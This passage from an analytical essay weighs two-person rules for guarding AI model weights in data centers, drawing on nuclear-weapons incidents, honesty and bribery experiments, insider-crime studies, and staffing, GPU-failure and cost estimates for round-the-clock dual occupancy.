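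The rarity of violations is harder to fix. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they are in breast cancer screening, where only 3 to 5 cases per 1,000 involve cancer. A data center escort might watch thousands of drive replacements over a career without seeing one theft. The experiments lasted about an hour or two, so they probably understate how much attention fades over months of uneventful work.

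### Can extra people reduce security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** Another engine gives an aircraft a backup, but it is also another engine that could catch fire and destroy the whole plane. Likewise, another guard could be an insider who helps the attackers.
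- **Social shirking:** Each guard may do less in the belief that the others will act.
- **Overcompensation:** People who feel safer may take greater risks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but showed how much the shirking argument depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

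| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85 percent per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, a second guard is worth having, and the harm comes from adding more than two. If one guard is 75 percent effective, shirking would have to lower each guard's effectiveness to 50 percent before the second added nothing, since 1 − 0.5² is 75 percent. But this calculation assumes that one guard's lapses are unrelated to the other's, which isn't true if, for example, both miss a theft because they are watching a video.

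Bunn also noted that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, so extra guards can reduce the danger from an insider by making sure nobody performs a critical task alone. A larger force may also be more willing to fight, because guards who expect to lose may run away.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's argument in a computer simulation. Adding guards backfired because of insiders, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. But he kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, so the result may apply more to hiring guards without adding supervision than to hiring guards in general. Bunn wrote that theory alone isn't enough to determine whether a site already has too many guards, and he recommended collecting data from mock attacks.

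In a server room, Sagan's warning applies most clearly to large groups. If six people stand around an open rack, each might assume that someone else is watching the technician's hands. Naming one person as the watcher would reduce that problem.

### Six warheads that nobody checked for

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles should have been unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight, flew to Barksdale the next morning, and stood there for about nine hours before a crew unloading the missiles found the mistake. By then, 36 hours had passed, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

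Four groups should have checked what the missiles were carrying before the flight, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that they did not follow the procedures. Minot had once used orange cones and placards to distinguish nuclear missiles from the others. By 2007, the only marking was a sheet of paper on the pylons that held the missiles.

If each of four independent groups missed an armed missile 10 percent of the time, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times. At Minot, though, the groups probably weren't independent. Each had reason to think the crew before it had done the check, and each successful handover made the missiles look more ordinary.

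After investigating, the US Air Force blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership. It said the system of nuclear checks was "either ignored or disregarded". It relieved three commanders, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Larry Welch, a retired general who led a separate review, told senators that nuclear inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A unit could therefore pass its inspections while its daily habits got worse.

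The two-person rule for nuclear weapons gave little protection, even with many people near the missiles, because nobody realized there were nuclear weapons there. The same could happen with a drive of model weights if someone labels it as blank. The second person would need to check what is on the drive, or at least compare its serial number with an independent record, before treating it as harmless.

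#### Missile crews in 2013 and 2014

Two officers staff each Minuteman launch center, and during a 24-hour shift one may sleep while the other stays on duty. The blast door must stay shut while one sleeps. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews breaking this rule. An open door would make it easier for an intruder to reach the launch equipment.

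The launch keys still protect against one officer acting alone, but a sleeping officer can't notice what the other is doing or whether the door is open. A company that keeps two people in a server room overnight would need to decide whether it wants to stop one person from acting alone or to have each person notice what the other does, because a rule that only counts people is met even when one of them is asleep.

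In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating without reporting it. It eventually suspended about 90 officers. Many of them had noticed what their colleagues were doing, so the failure was in reporting it. The tests had become a route to promotion, and an officer who reported a friend could end that friend's career. Loyalty may keep a witness silent even when the two people never planned a crime together.

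### Watching work you don't understand

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud computing systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers couldn't work on the systems directly, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. But many escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers did, and some couldn't tell whether a command was malicious.

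This was a form of dual control because the engineer couldn't act without the escort. It would have stopped an engineer from logging in alone at night, but it did little to stop one from sending a harmful command with an innocent description. If a script described as a disk check also copies files to another machine, an escort who can't read the script may run it and record that everything went normally.

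Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. The Department of Defense later demanded an outside audit and barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. Excluding those engineers reduces the risk that a hostile government will influence the person who writes the commands, but it doesn't help an escort understand the commands, so a skilled engineer elsewhere could still deceive the same escort.

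An escort without technical training can still enforce simple rules. For example, the escort can see that a technician has opened rack 14 instead of rack 12, has brought in a phone, or is leaving with two drives after replacing one. These rules should be concrete enough that the escort never has to judge whether the technician's explanation is plausible. Work that requires such a judgment needs a technically trained escort.

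#### Does mere presence deter?

The cockpit rule adopted after the Germanwings crash relied on a similar idea, that a flight attendant may deter a pilot without understanding the controls. Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, and several other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, after European regulators let airlines decide whether to keep it.

The co-pilot seems to have wanted to be alone when he crashed the plane. French investigators found that on the previous flight that day, he had briefly set the target altitude to 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit. He then waited for the captain to leave again before starting the fatal descent. Still, someone determined to die might have gone ahead with an attendant present.

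Deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether requiring the attendant's presence prevented any. An airline may go decades without one whether it kept the rule or dropped it.

Thieves have more to lose than suicidal pilots, so a witness may deter them more. A second person who notices only 10 percent of mistakes is a poor safeguard against them, but a 10 percent chance of detection might be enough to deter an engineer who could lose a well-paid job and go to prison. It would probably be less of a deterrent to someone working for a foreign state, especially if that state offers money and a safe place to live.

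If a partner pays attention 90 percent of the time, an honest mistake at a random moment has a 90 percent chance of being seen, but a thief can wait until the partner turns around. The catch rates from hospitals therefore probably overstate how often a partner would see a deliberate theft.

### What helps the second person notice more?

**Independent checks** have some of the best experimental support. In the server room, the partner should have a separate copy of the work order and read the rack number and the drive's serial number from the equipment before the technician says anything. This catches mistakes well because two people who look separately are less likely to misread the same digit. It also prevents a thief from giving the partner a false serial number, but the thief can still do something that isn't on the order, such as plugging a device into the back of the rack.

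Each person should also be accountable for their own check. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, having two people became an advantage again when they expected individual feedback. A supervisor could compare each partner's record with video of a few randomly chosen jobs. This should help against theft as well as error, provided the supervisor isn't one of the two people on the job.

Defined stop points give the partner set times to check the work and a routine reason to interrupt. The technician might have to stop before opening the rack, after removing the old drive, and before leaving the room. Work resumes only after the partner has compared what is there with the work order. A junior partner can then make a senior engineer wait without accusing anyone.

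Stop points probably help less against theft than against mistakes, because a thief knows when the checks will happen. Someone could attach a device just after one check and remove it before the next. The partner therefore has to keep watching between stops, and the final check should cover the whole rack, not only the drive the technician replaced.

**Planted errors** help counter people's tendency to miss problems they rarely see. Airport scanners insert false images of weapons into X-rays of bags so that screeners see threats more often. A data center could plant a wrong serial number on a work order or have a technician pocket a dummy drive. These tests also measure whether the partner is paying attention, which a badge log can't do. Even if partners catch all of 20 staged thefts, the real miss rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so a few successful tests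 don't show that partners are reliable.

Test results apply to real thefts only as far as the staged attempts resemble what a thief would do. Bunn noted that guards in mock attacks know when the exercise is taking place, which makes it less realistic. Unannounced tests avoid this problem, but they let a real thief who is caught claim it was a drill. Someone outside the room should hold the list of planned tests, and the partner should report every incident as real until that person confirms it was a test.

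Equal competence may matter most when the work is complex. In Westbrook's trial, only experienced nurses clearly benefited from an independent second check. The digital escorts didn't know enough to perform such a check. Two people with the same training can recognize each other's mistakes and are harder to fool with a technical excuse. But a partner who could spot a subtle theft could also carry one out. The experts whom the Department of Defense keeps off nuclear two-person teams pose a similar risk.

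## How likely are two people to act together?

The usual argument for a two-person rule is that two dishonest people will rarely be paired. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is corrupt, meaning willing to steal given the chance. If each person's honesty is independent of the other's, both members of a pair will be corrupt 1 time in 1,000,000 (0.001 × 0.001).

But a corrupt person can also try to recruit an honest partner. In about 2 pairs out of 1,000, exactly one member is corrupt. If that person can recruit the partner 5 percent of the time, the chance that both will take part is about 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the chance that both were already corrupt. Vetting also helps less than it would if people acted independently. Halving the share of corrupt staff would cut the chance that both are already corrupt to a quarter, but the chance that one recruits the other only to half.

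Nobody knows the true value of either number. The 5 percent matters more, and there is some evidence about how partners affect each other's honesty.

### Are people more honest in pairs?

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of participants in Germany play a dice game. One player rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The other saw that number, rolled a die in private and typed in a second number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds. Some participants played both roles alone.

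| Who played | Share of rounds with matching numbers |
|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 17% |
| One person in both roles | 55% |
| Two people who both gain from a match | 82% |
| Two people, where the second earns €1 whether or not the numbers match | 42% |

When both players gained from a match, half of the second players reported one in all 20 rounds, which is practically impossible with honest reporting. Five of the first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people treat a partner's blatant lying as an "invitation to lie".

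They got similar results in the United Kingdom. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another team repeated the main version and found a smaller effect.

The players couldn't see each other's dice, and nobody could catch or punish them. In a server room, the partner can see a theft, and both people could go to prison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a watchful partner deters theft, but it suggests that a partner can make dishonesty easier when both people share the gain.

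*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0 is honest and 100 is the most profitable lie, groups averaged 36. Results varied widely between tasks, with scores of 33 in the two-player dice game and 9 in a common puzzle task. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) criticized a different analysis of dishonesty research for averaging results that weren't comparable, and the same caution applies here.

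Some of the comparisons are more useful than the average:

- Groups scored 47 in laboratories but only 13 in field settings, perhaps because laboratory studies attract people who want to earn money.
- Groups lied less when their lies hurt someone other than the experimenter.
- Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two.
- In the repeated dice game, 68 percent of second players matched every time if the first player always reported a six, compared with 26 percent otherwise.

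In one experiment, the researchers first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers scored 16 and pairs of rule violators scored 41. An insider who can tell which colleagues bend rules therefore has a better chance of finding an accomplice than one who has to guess. Leib and colleagues left out experiments in which participants risked punishment, so their results probably overstate how much people would lie at work.

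#### Are two officials harder to bribe than one?

Many organizations try to prevent corruption by requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule often called the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this rule with a bribery game. One player could offer a bribe to an official, who could accept or reject it. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favor at a small personal cost, or keep the money and do nothing. The favor gave the briber 16 units but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity.

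In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they tried again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

If each official would do the favor 40 percent of the time and they decided independently, both would agree only 16 percent of the time. But Schikora found that corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one. The same players met for ten rounds, so officials could earn more by returning favors and attracting further bribes. The officials' messages suggest that pairs were better at working this out, and that talking about profit left less room for concern about others.

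Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single game but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which a second decider increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption. Three small bribery games can't establish whether two deciders are usually better or worse than one, but they are a good reason not to estimate the chance that both people are corrupt by multiplying their individual chances as if these were independent.

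### How often do real insiders have accomplices?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

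Accomplices may cause larger losses because they can get around controls together, as ACFE suggests, but bigger schemes may also need more people. About half of the accomplices were fellow employees, and most of the rest were vendors or customers.

These figures show how often a known fraudster had help. They leave out all the pairs who never stole anything, so they don't mean that half of all pairs would collude. Most of the frauds also didn't involve a two-person rule.

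The sample may contain too many conspiracies or too few. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and each accomplice is another person who might talk, so conspiracies may be easier to discover. Examiners are also more likely to investigate large losses, which more often involve several people. But accomplices can vouch for each other and hide a fraud completely.

The study closest to the problem of guarding nuclear material is *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990). It was written for RAND, a research organization that the US Department of Energy had asked about threats to its nuclear weapons programs. There were too few nuclear cases to study, so *Insider Crime* examined 62 bank thefts, armored-car robberies, museum thefts and similar crimes.

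Lone insiders committed 18 of the 62 crimes, and groups made up only of insiders committed 12. Insiders worked with outsiders in the other 32, eight of which involved more than one insider. In total, 20 crimes, about a third, involved at least two insiders.

In most of the 12 crimes by groups of insiders, nobody needed a partner to reach the target. Hoffman and colleagues thought the partners mainly gave each other psychological support. A two-person rule would also give an insider a practical reason to recruit a colleague.

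The researchers started with 97 crimes. They dropped 22, mostly because there was too little public information or the case was unsolved, and another 13 because the organizations wouldn't cooperate. Most of these organizations were banks and armored-car companies, which are among the most likely to divide access between employees. Leaving out unsolved crimes may also have removed the most successful conspiracies. None of the remaining targets was as secure as a nuclear facility.

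Hoffman and colleagues judged that a lack of shared responsibility contributed to eight of the crimes. One Nevada bank prohibited employees from opening the vault alone but didn't enforce the rule. A supervisor returned at night with two accomplices and took $2.7 million. The study can't show how many thefts such rules prevented, because thefts that never happened aren't in its sample.

### What if the insider can choose the partner?

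The estimate of 1 in 10,000 assumes that an insider has one partner and can't pick a better one. That assumption failed in one of the RAND cases. A guard at an armored-car company was promoted to captain and used his position to hire his son under a false name, because the son had a criminal record. He then placed his son, who on paper was an unrelated employee, where the two of them could rob an armored car.

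Most insiders can't hire a relative, but they may be able to sound out many colleagues. Suppose 20 people work at a site, one of them is corrupt, and each of the other 19 has a 5 percent chance of being willing to join. An insider with a fixed partner has a 5 percent chance of finding an accomplice, while one who can approach all 19 colleagues has a 62 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

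If a site has 20 employees and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one is corrupt. The chance of a corrupt pair is then about 1 in 1,000 if partners are fixed, but 1 in 80 if a corrupt employee can safely approach everyone else.

A colleague whom the insider approaches may report it. The next table assumes that the insider asks colleagues one at a time until one joins or reports the approach, and that the others refuse and tell no one.

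| Share of colleagues who would report an approach | Chance that the insider finds an accomplice | Chance that someone reports the insider first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 0% |
| 5% | 43% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 9% | 91% |

Even a modest willingness among colleagues to report an approach makes a large difference. If half of them would report it, being able to choose whom to approach helps the insider little, and the insider will almost certainly be caught.

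A careful insider, though, would test a partner before openly proposing anything. In the dice game, a player could signal dishonesty by reporting sixes, without saying anything incriminating. In a server room, a technician might skip a serial number check and see whether the partner objects. If the partner says nothing, the technician has learned that the partner may tolerate rule-breaking, and there is little for anyone to report.

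Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, recommends that managers look for early signs of group dishonesty and act on them, because dishonesty spreads from one member to another. This is a reason to take small breaches seriously even when they do no direct harm.

### Random pairing and rotation

Suppose an insider at the 20-person site has already found an accomplice. If a computer draws the insider's partner at random for each shift, the accomplice has a 1 in 19 chance of being chosen. Random pairing is strong protection if the theft has to happen on a particular night, such as the only night a valuable drive is in the building.

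Random pairing is much weaker if the two accomplices can carry out the theft on any night. They would have to wait 19 shifts on average to be paired, and they have a 93 percent chance of at least one shift together within 50, so random pairing delays the theft by a few weeks. Staff must also be unable to swap shifts freely, or the accomplices can arrange to work together. A supervisor could look for pairs who work together more often than expected by chance.

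The insider may also be able to make a shift favorable. At an armored-car company in Chicago, a guard persuaded the two employees on duty with him to leave, let in six accomplices and escaped with $4.3 million. He didn't need his colleagues to be corrupt. A random draw wouldn't have prevented this, but an alarm that sounded when only one person remained might have.

One drawback of rotation is that each new partner gives an insider another potential accomplice to assess, in private and with a good excuse to talk. If nobody reports approaches, moving from fixed pairs to full rotation could raise the insider's chance of finding an accomplice from 5 to 62 percent. When people do report them, rotation mostly gives the insider more chances to get caught, so an organization that rotates its staff needs to make reporting easy.

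Rotation is most useful against thefts that require ongoing concealment. Ten of the 12 crimes by groups of insiders in the RAND study continued for an extended period, and Hoffman and colleagues thought that rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of the 12. But someone who needs to copy a file only once can finish before the next rotation.

#### Should partners stay together?

Two people who have worked together for a year probably spend less time explaining steps to each other. They also know each other's habits, so one may notice when the other does something unusual. Splitting them up loses some of that knowledge.

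Familiarity can also make it safer to suggest a crime. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that employees who work in teams every day learn whom they can trust, so proposing a theft is less risky. In *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), pairs of players built lasting bribery relationships by returning favors, even though this harmed others. Leib and colleagues found that lying increased over repeated rounds.

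By contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found that adding a second person reduced bribery only when players repeated the game. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that commitment to another person had no effect on dishonesty, while an oath to be honest reduced it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble two people sharing night shifts for a year.

If long acquaintance tripled the chance of recruiting a partner, from 5 to 15 percent, the risk for a fixed pair would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300. That is still lower than the risk if an insider could approach 19 people who would all keep quiet about it. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small team together for several months, draw pairs from it at random, and then move some of its members. People would learn the work and one another's habits without always having the same partner.

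### Partners from separate organizations

An organization can also require the two people to come from different employers, as ICANN does with the outside officers for its root key. People from different employers have different managers and are less likely to be friends. Suppose an insider has to recruit one of ten outsiders, of whom 1 percent would join and 50 percent would report the approach. The insider's chance of finding an accomplice is about 2 percent, compared with 9 percent among colleagues who are just as likely to report but more willing to join.

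Choosing a partner from an outside firm does not always prevent collusion. Vendors made up 29 percent of accomplices in ACFE's fraud cases, and customers made up 11 percent. The median loss was $240,000 when vendors were involved, $372,000 when customers were, and $200,000 when the accomplices were other employees. An outside firm may depend on the insider's goodwill for its next contract. The partner's employer should therefore have no business that the insider can influence, and it should be able to refuse access without losing money.

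### A third person watching from elsewhere

With a remote observer, an insider has to recruit or deceive one more person. If the chance that the pair is corrupt is 1 in 10,000, and a corrupt pair has a 1 percent chance of recruiting the observer, the chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in 1,000,000.

But the pair can succeed without recruiting the observer if the observer isn't paying attention. If the observer notices half of all thefts, the risk falls only to about 1 in 20,000. Two people can also hide a theft better than one, because one can block the camera while the other works. The observer is most useful with several camera angles and a copy of the work order, and a recording lets someone else check the work later.

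The observer should not be a member of the same team. In the experiments, groups of three were no more honest than pairs, but all three members usually shared the profit. That result may not apply to an observer whose name the pair doesn't know and who has no stake in finishing the job quickly.

Extra monitoring may also weaken people's own motivation to be honest. Schulze and Frank (2003) found this effect in an experiment reported in *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, although the possibility of detection also deterred some corruption. They concluded that monitoring could either reduce or increase corruption overall. For a very valuable asset, deterrence probably matters more, but managers should avoid treating cameras as a replacement for loyalty.

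### Rewards for reporting

In the simple model, raising the share of colleagues who report an approach from 5 to 20 percent cuts the insider's chance of finding an accomplice from 43 to 20 percent. Reporting already matters in practice, since employees supplied more than half of the tips in ACFE's cases.

A reward for coming forward may have to compete with hush money, as it would have in one of the RAND cases. A cargo agent at an international airline planned a robbery with a colleague, who then backed out. The agent paid him $10,000 to keep quiet, and the robbers took almost $6 million in cash and jewels. The colleague had no obvious reason to come forward, because he had helped to plan the crime and might have faced charges. A larger reward and a promise of leniency might have changed his mind. Leib likewise suggests forgiving people for their part in wrongdoing if they disclose it.

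A reward can lead to false accusations, so investigators would need evidence before acting against anyone. The organization could also have security staff pose as corrupt colleagues to measure how many people report an approach. A real insider's colleagues might then report a serious proposal because they suspected a test. If the tests were too frequent, though, partners might stop trusting each other enough to work well.

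A foreign government could offer an accomplice far more than an employer would pay for reporting the plot. But a person who takes the employer's offer keeps their job and doesn't risk prison. The offer also stays open after the theft, so an insider has to worry for years that the accomplice will report them. These incentives don't work as well on a partner whose family is under threat, and the model leaves such cases out.

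## What does it cost to keep two people present around the clock in an AI data center?

Random pairing and rotation require a pool of vetted staff, and keeping one position filled day and night takes about five employees. In 1986 guidance, the US Social Security Administration subtracted 303.5 hours for holidays, sickness and other leave from a working year of 2,080 hours, leaving 1,776.5 productive hours per employee. Rounding that to 1,800 and dividing it into the 8,760 hours in a year gives a staffing factor of 4.9 employees per position.

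Real organizations may need more. The Virginia Department of Corrections (2024) had been using an average factor of 5.13. A consultant's review found that the factor should be 21 percent higher, or about 6.2, partly because the department was hiring many new officers, who train for a long time before they can fill a post. A data center with high turnover and slow vetting would have the same problem.

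### Staffing six zones

Suppose a company wants to keep six protected zones occupied at all times. It needs about 29 employees to keep one person in each zone, and about 58 to keep two. The cost of the 29 extra employees depends on their pay.

There is no obvious published wage for people who guard model weights, but the pay of people with US security clearances is a reasonable substitute. ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), a survey by a job site, puts average pay for mid-level IT staff with a clearance at $115,602. Employers also pay for benefits, and wages make up only 70 percent of private employers' spending on compensation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). That implies a full cost of about $165,000 per employee, or $4.8 million a year for the 29 extra people. This estimate is probably a little high,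 because the bureau counts paid leave as a benefit and an annual salary already includes it. But people cleared for the most sensitive top-secret material cost more. They earn $139,261 on average, which implies a full cost of about $199,000 each by the same method.

Breaks add to the total. Lexipol, a company that advises prisons and police forces, notes that some posts can stand empty while the person on duty eats. In a two-person zone, if one person goes to lunch, the other has to leave too unless somebody takes over. If twelve people each take an hour of breaks in an eight-hour shift, they need 12 hours of cover. A relief worker who also takes breaks can provide seven, so the site needs two more people on every shift.

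| Assumption | Employees for one person per zone | Employees for two people per zone | Yearly cost of the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4.9, no cover for breaks | 29 | 58 | $4.8 million |
| Factor of 4.9, with cover for breaks | 34 | 68 | $5.6 million |
| Virginia's updated factor of 6.2, no separate cover for breaks | 37 | 74 | $6.1 million |

These figures all assume that somebody has to be in every zone all the time. A dual-occupancy rule also allows an empty room, and the SL5 draft's requirement that two people be present "at all times" could mean day and night or only when anyone is inside. The difference in cost depends on how often people need to work on the machines.

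### How often does a machine need hands?

AI companies train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), usually eight to a server. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. That is about eight interruptions a day, or 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

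More recent runs at Meta have been interrupted less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78 percent of them. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have 4.7 interruptions a day, 3.7 of them from hardware.

Failure rates vary a lot between clusters, though. Lablup, a software company, helped run a cluster of 504 newer GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as the rate from their smaller job would predict.

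Many of these failures don't require anyone to enter the room. The GPUs in Lablup's cluster reported an error code for ten of the 17 failures. The recommended response was to reset the GPU for six of them, restart the program for two, and reboot the server for two, all of which an operator can normally do remotely. But three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use, so some faults probably keep returning until somebody replaces a part.

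*Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often restarting on the same hardware fixes a failure. Restarts resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures needed only a remote reset, so neither study gives the share that needed an in-person visit.

Hardware failure rates are a better guide. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. If those rates are per server, a cluster of 2,048 servers (16,384 GPUs) would have 1.4 to 3.4 failures a day. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster where engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring faults and excluding bad machines before training. At 0.1 percent, 2,048 servers would have about two failures a day.

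Network faults add a little. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of the links between Alibaba's servers and their nearest switches fail each month. With one link per GPU, about nine would fail each month.

One to four visits a day is therefore a reasonable guess for a cluster of this size. This excludes planned upgrades and parts that fail without interrupting training, such as a backup power supply. If each visit takes two people an hour, four visits use eight hours of staff time a day. Keeping two people in each of six zones around the clock uses 288 hours, so nearly all of the money in the table would pay people to wait.

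### What does a delay cost?

Paying people to wait could still make sense if delays were very expensive. In most large training systems, all the GPUs have to work at once, so one failure stops the whole job. If 16,384 GPUs cost $2 an hour each, an illustrative rental price, stopping the job costs about $33,000 an hour, or $5,500 for every ten minutes. If each of the 3.7 daily hardware faults stopped the job for an hour while a second person drove to the site, the company would lose about $44 million a year, several times the cost of having two people in every zone.

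Spare machines usually prevent this. When a server fails, software can remove it from the job, bring in a spare and resume from the last saved checkpoint. Lablup describes a cluster with 60 servers for training and three spares, where the median interval between automatic restart attempts was 11 minutes. Such restarts are too slow for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that stopping for ten minutes every 18 minutes would leave only 44 percent of the time for training, so they divided the GPUs into groups that can continue while one group recovers. This cut each stoppage to three minutes.

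None of these methods requires waiting for a technician. Once the job is running again, only the broken server's eight GPUs sit idle, so a second person who arrives an hour late costs the company $16 instead of $33,000.

Spares don't solve every problem. In Lablup's cluster, automatic retries succeeded in only four of 12 episodes. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that produced numerical errors, and some of those investigations took days. Most of that time goes into finding the fault, so having two people beside the racks would not help much. A failed switch is a stronger reason for a quick visit, because it can cut off many servers at once and use up the spares.

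### How can an operator manage with fewer people?

#### Scheduled visits to empty halls

An operator could leave the halls empty and send in a pair on a schedule. Repairs may not be much slower than they are now. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, says that physical repairs in data centers usually take days, although technicians complete some urgent ones within hours.

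The table assumes four faults a day, each of which leaves one server idle until the next visit.

| Visits | Average wait | Servers out of use just before a visit | Yearly cost of idle servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 4 | $280,000 |
| Twice a week | 42 hours | 14 | $980,000 |
| Weekly | 84 hours | 28 | $2.0 million |

Staffing one eight-hour shift a day with two people takes about 3.2 employees and costs about $540,000 a year. Including the cost of servers that sit idle between visits, daily visits cost about $0.8 million a year, compared with $9.6 million for keeping two people in all six zones around the clock. Even weekly visits would leave at most 1.4 percent of the servers idle, less than the roughly 5 percent that Lablup's cluster kept in reserve.

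In practice, the crew would have to be larger than 3.2 people, because the company needs an on-call pair for emergencies and enough staff to make random pairing worthwhile, but even 12 people would be far fewer than 58. Scheduled visits also concentrate the risk of theft into a few hours a day, when the company can have somebody watch the cameras closely. At other times, any movement is a reason to send guards.

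The main drawback of requiring two people is a slower response to emergencies. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* describes an outage in which too few people were on site to restart the cooling units, so an automated system shut down servers to keep them from overheating. To reduce this risk, a company could put the cooling and power equipment outside the protected zone, where ordinary staff can reach it alone.

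#### Fewer or smaller zones

Going from six zones to two would cut round-the-clock staffing from 58 employees to 19. But if the company merges rooms to do this, two people in a very large hall may not be able to see each other. The company can also shrink the zones only so far, because every server that runs a protected model holds at least part of its weights. If most of the company's GPUs run protected models, it will have to protect most of the building.

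#### Robots

Some repairs are simple enough for a machine. When a network link fails, technicians at Microsoft usually start by unplugging the transceiver, a small module at the end of the cable, and plugging it back in after a few seconds. Hong and colleagues built a robot arm that can do this and another robot that inspects and cleans the connection. Together, the two robots take a few minutes. The arm has a slim gripper to avoid disturbing neighboring cables, which human technicians sometimes do and which can cause new faults.

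In 2024 the researchers thought that a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* reports that Meta is now testing robots that swap cables, restart servers and reseat components. The robots are slower than people and work under supervision. One Meta worker guessed that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some jobs that involve a lot of cabling.

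Robots also create a new security risk, because someone who controls a robot arm could use it to connect a device to a server without entering the room. The operator should therefore require dual authorization for unusual commands. In a Red Zone, the robot would need a wired connection because the SL5 draft bans wireless devices there. Two people would still have to enter the room to repair the robot when it breaks down.

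#### A second person on camera

With one person in each zone and a remote observer for every three zones, the company needs eight positions instead of 12, or 39 employees instead of 58. This saves much less than emptying the halls, and it leaves someone physically alone with the servers, with no second person there to step in. Each observer has to watch three rooms, and the video has to leave the protected zone, which creates another connection to secure.

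#### Escorted vendors

Many of IBM's hardware failures needed a repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE*. Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, a vendor's technician doesn't count as one of the two authorized people, so a visit puts at least three people in the room and saves the company's own vetted staff no time. The company might do better to have its own pair replace the whole server and remove every part that stores data, then let the vendor repair the rest in an ordinary workshop.

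### Is money or staff the bigger obstacle?

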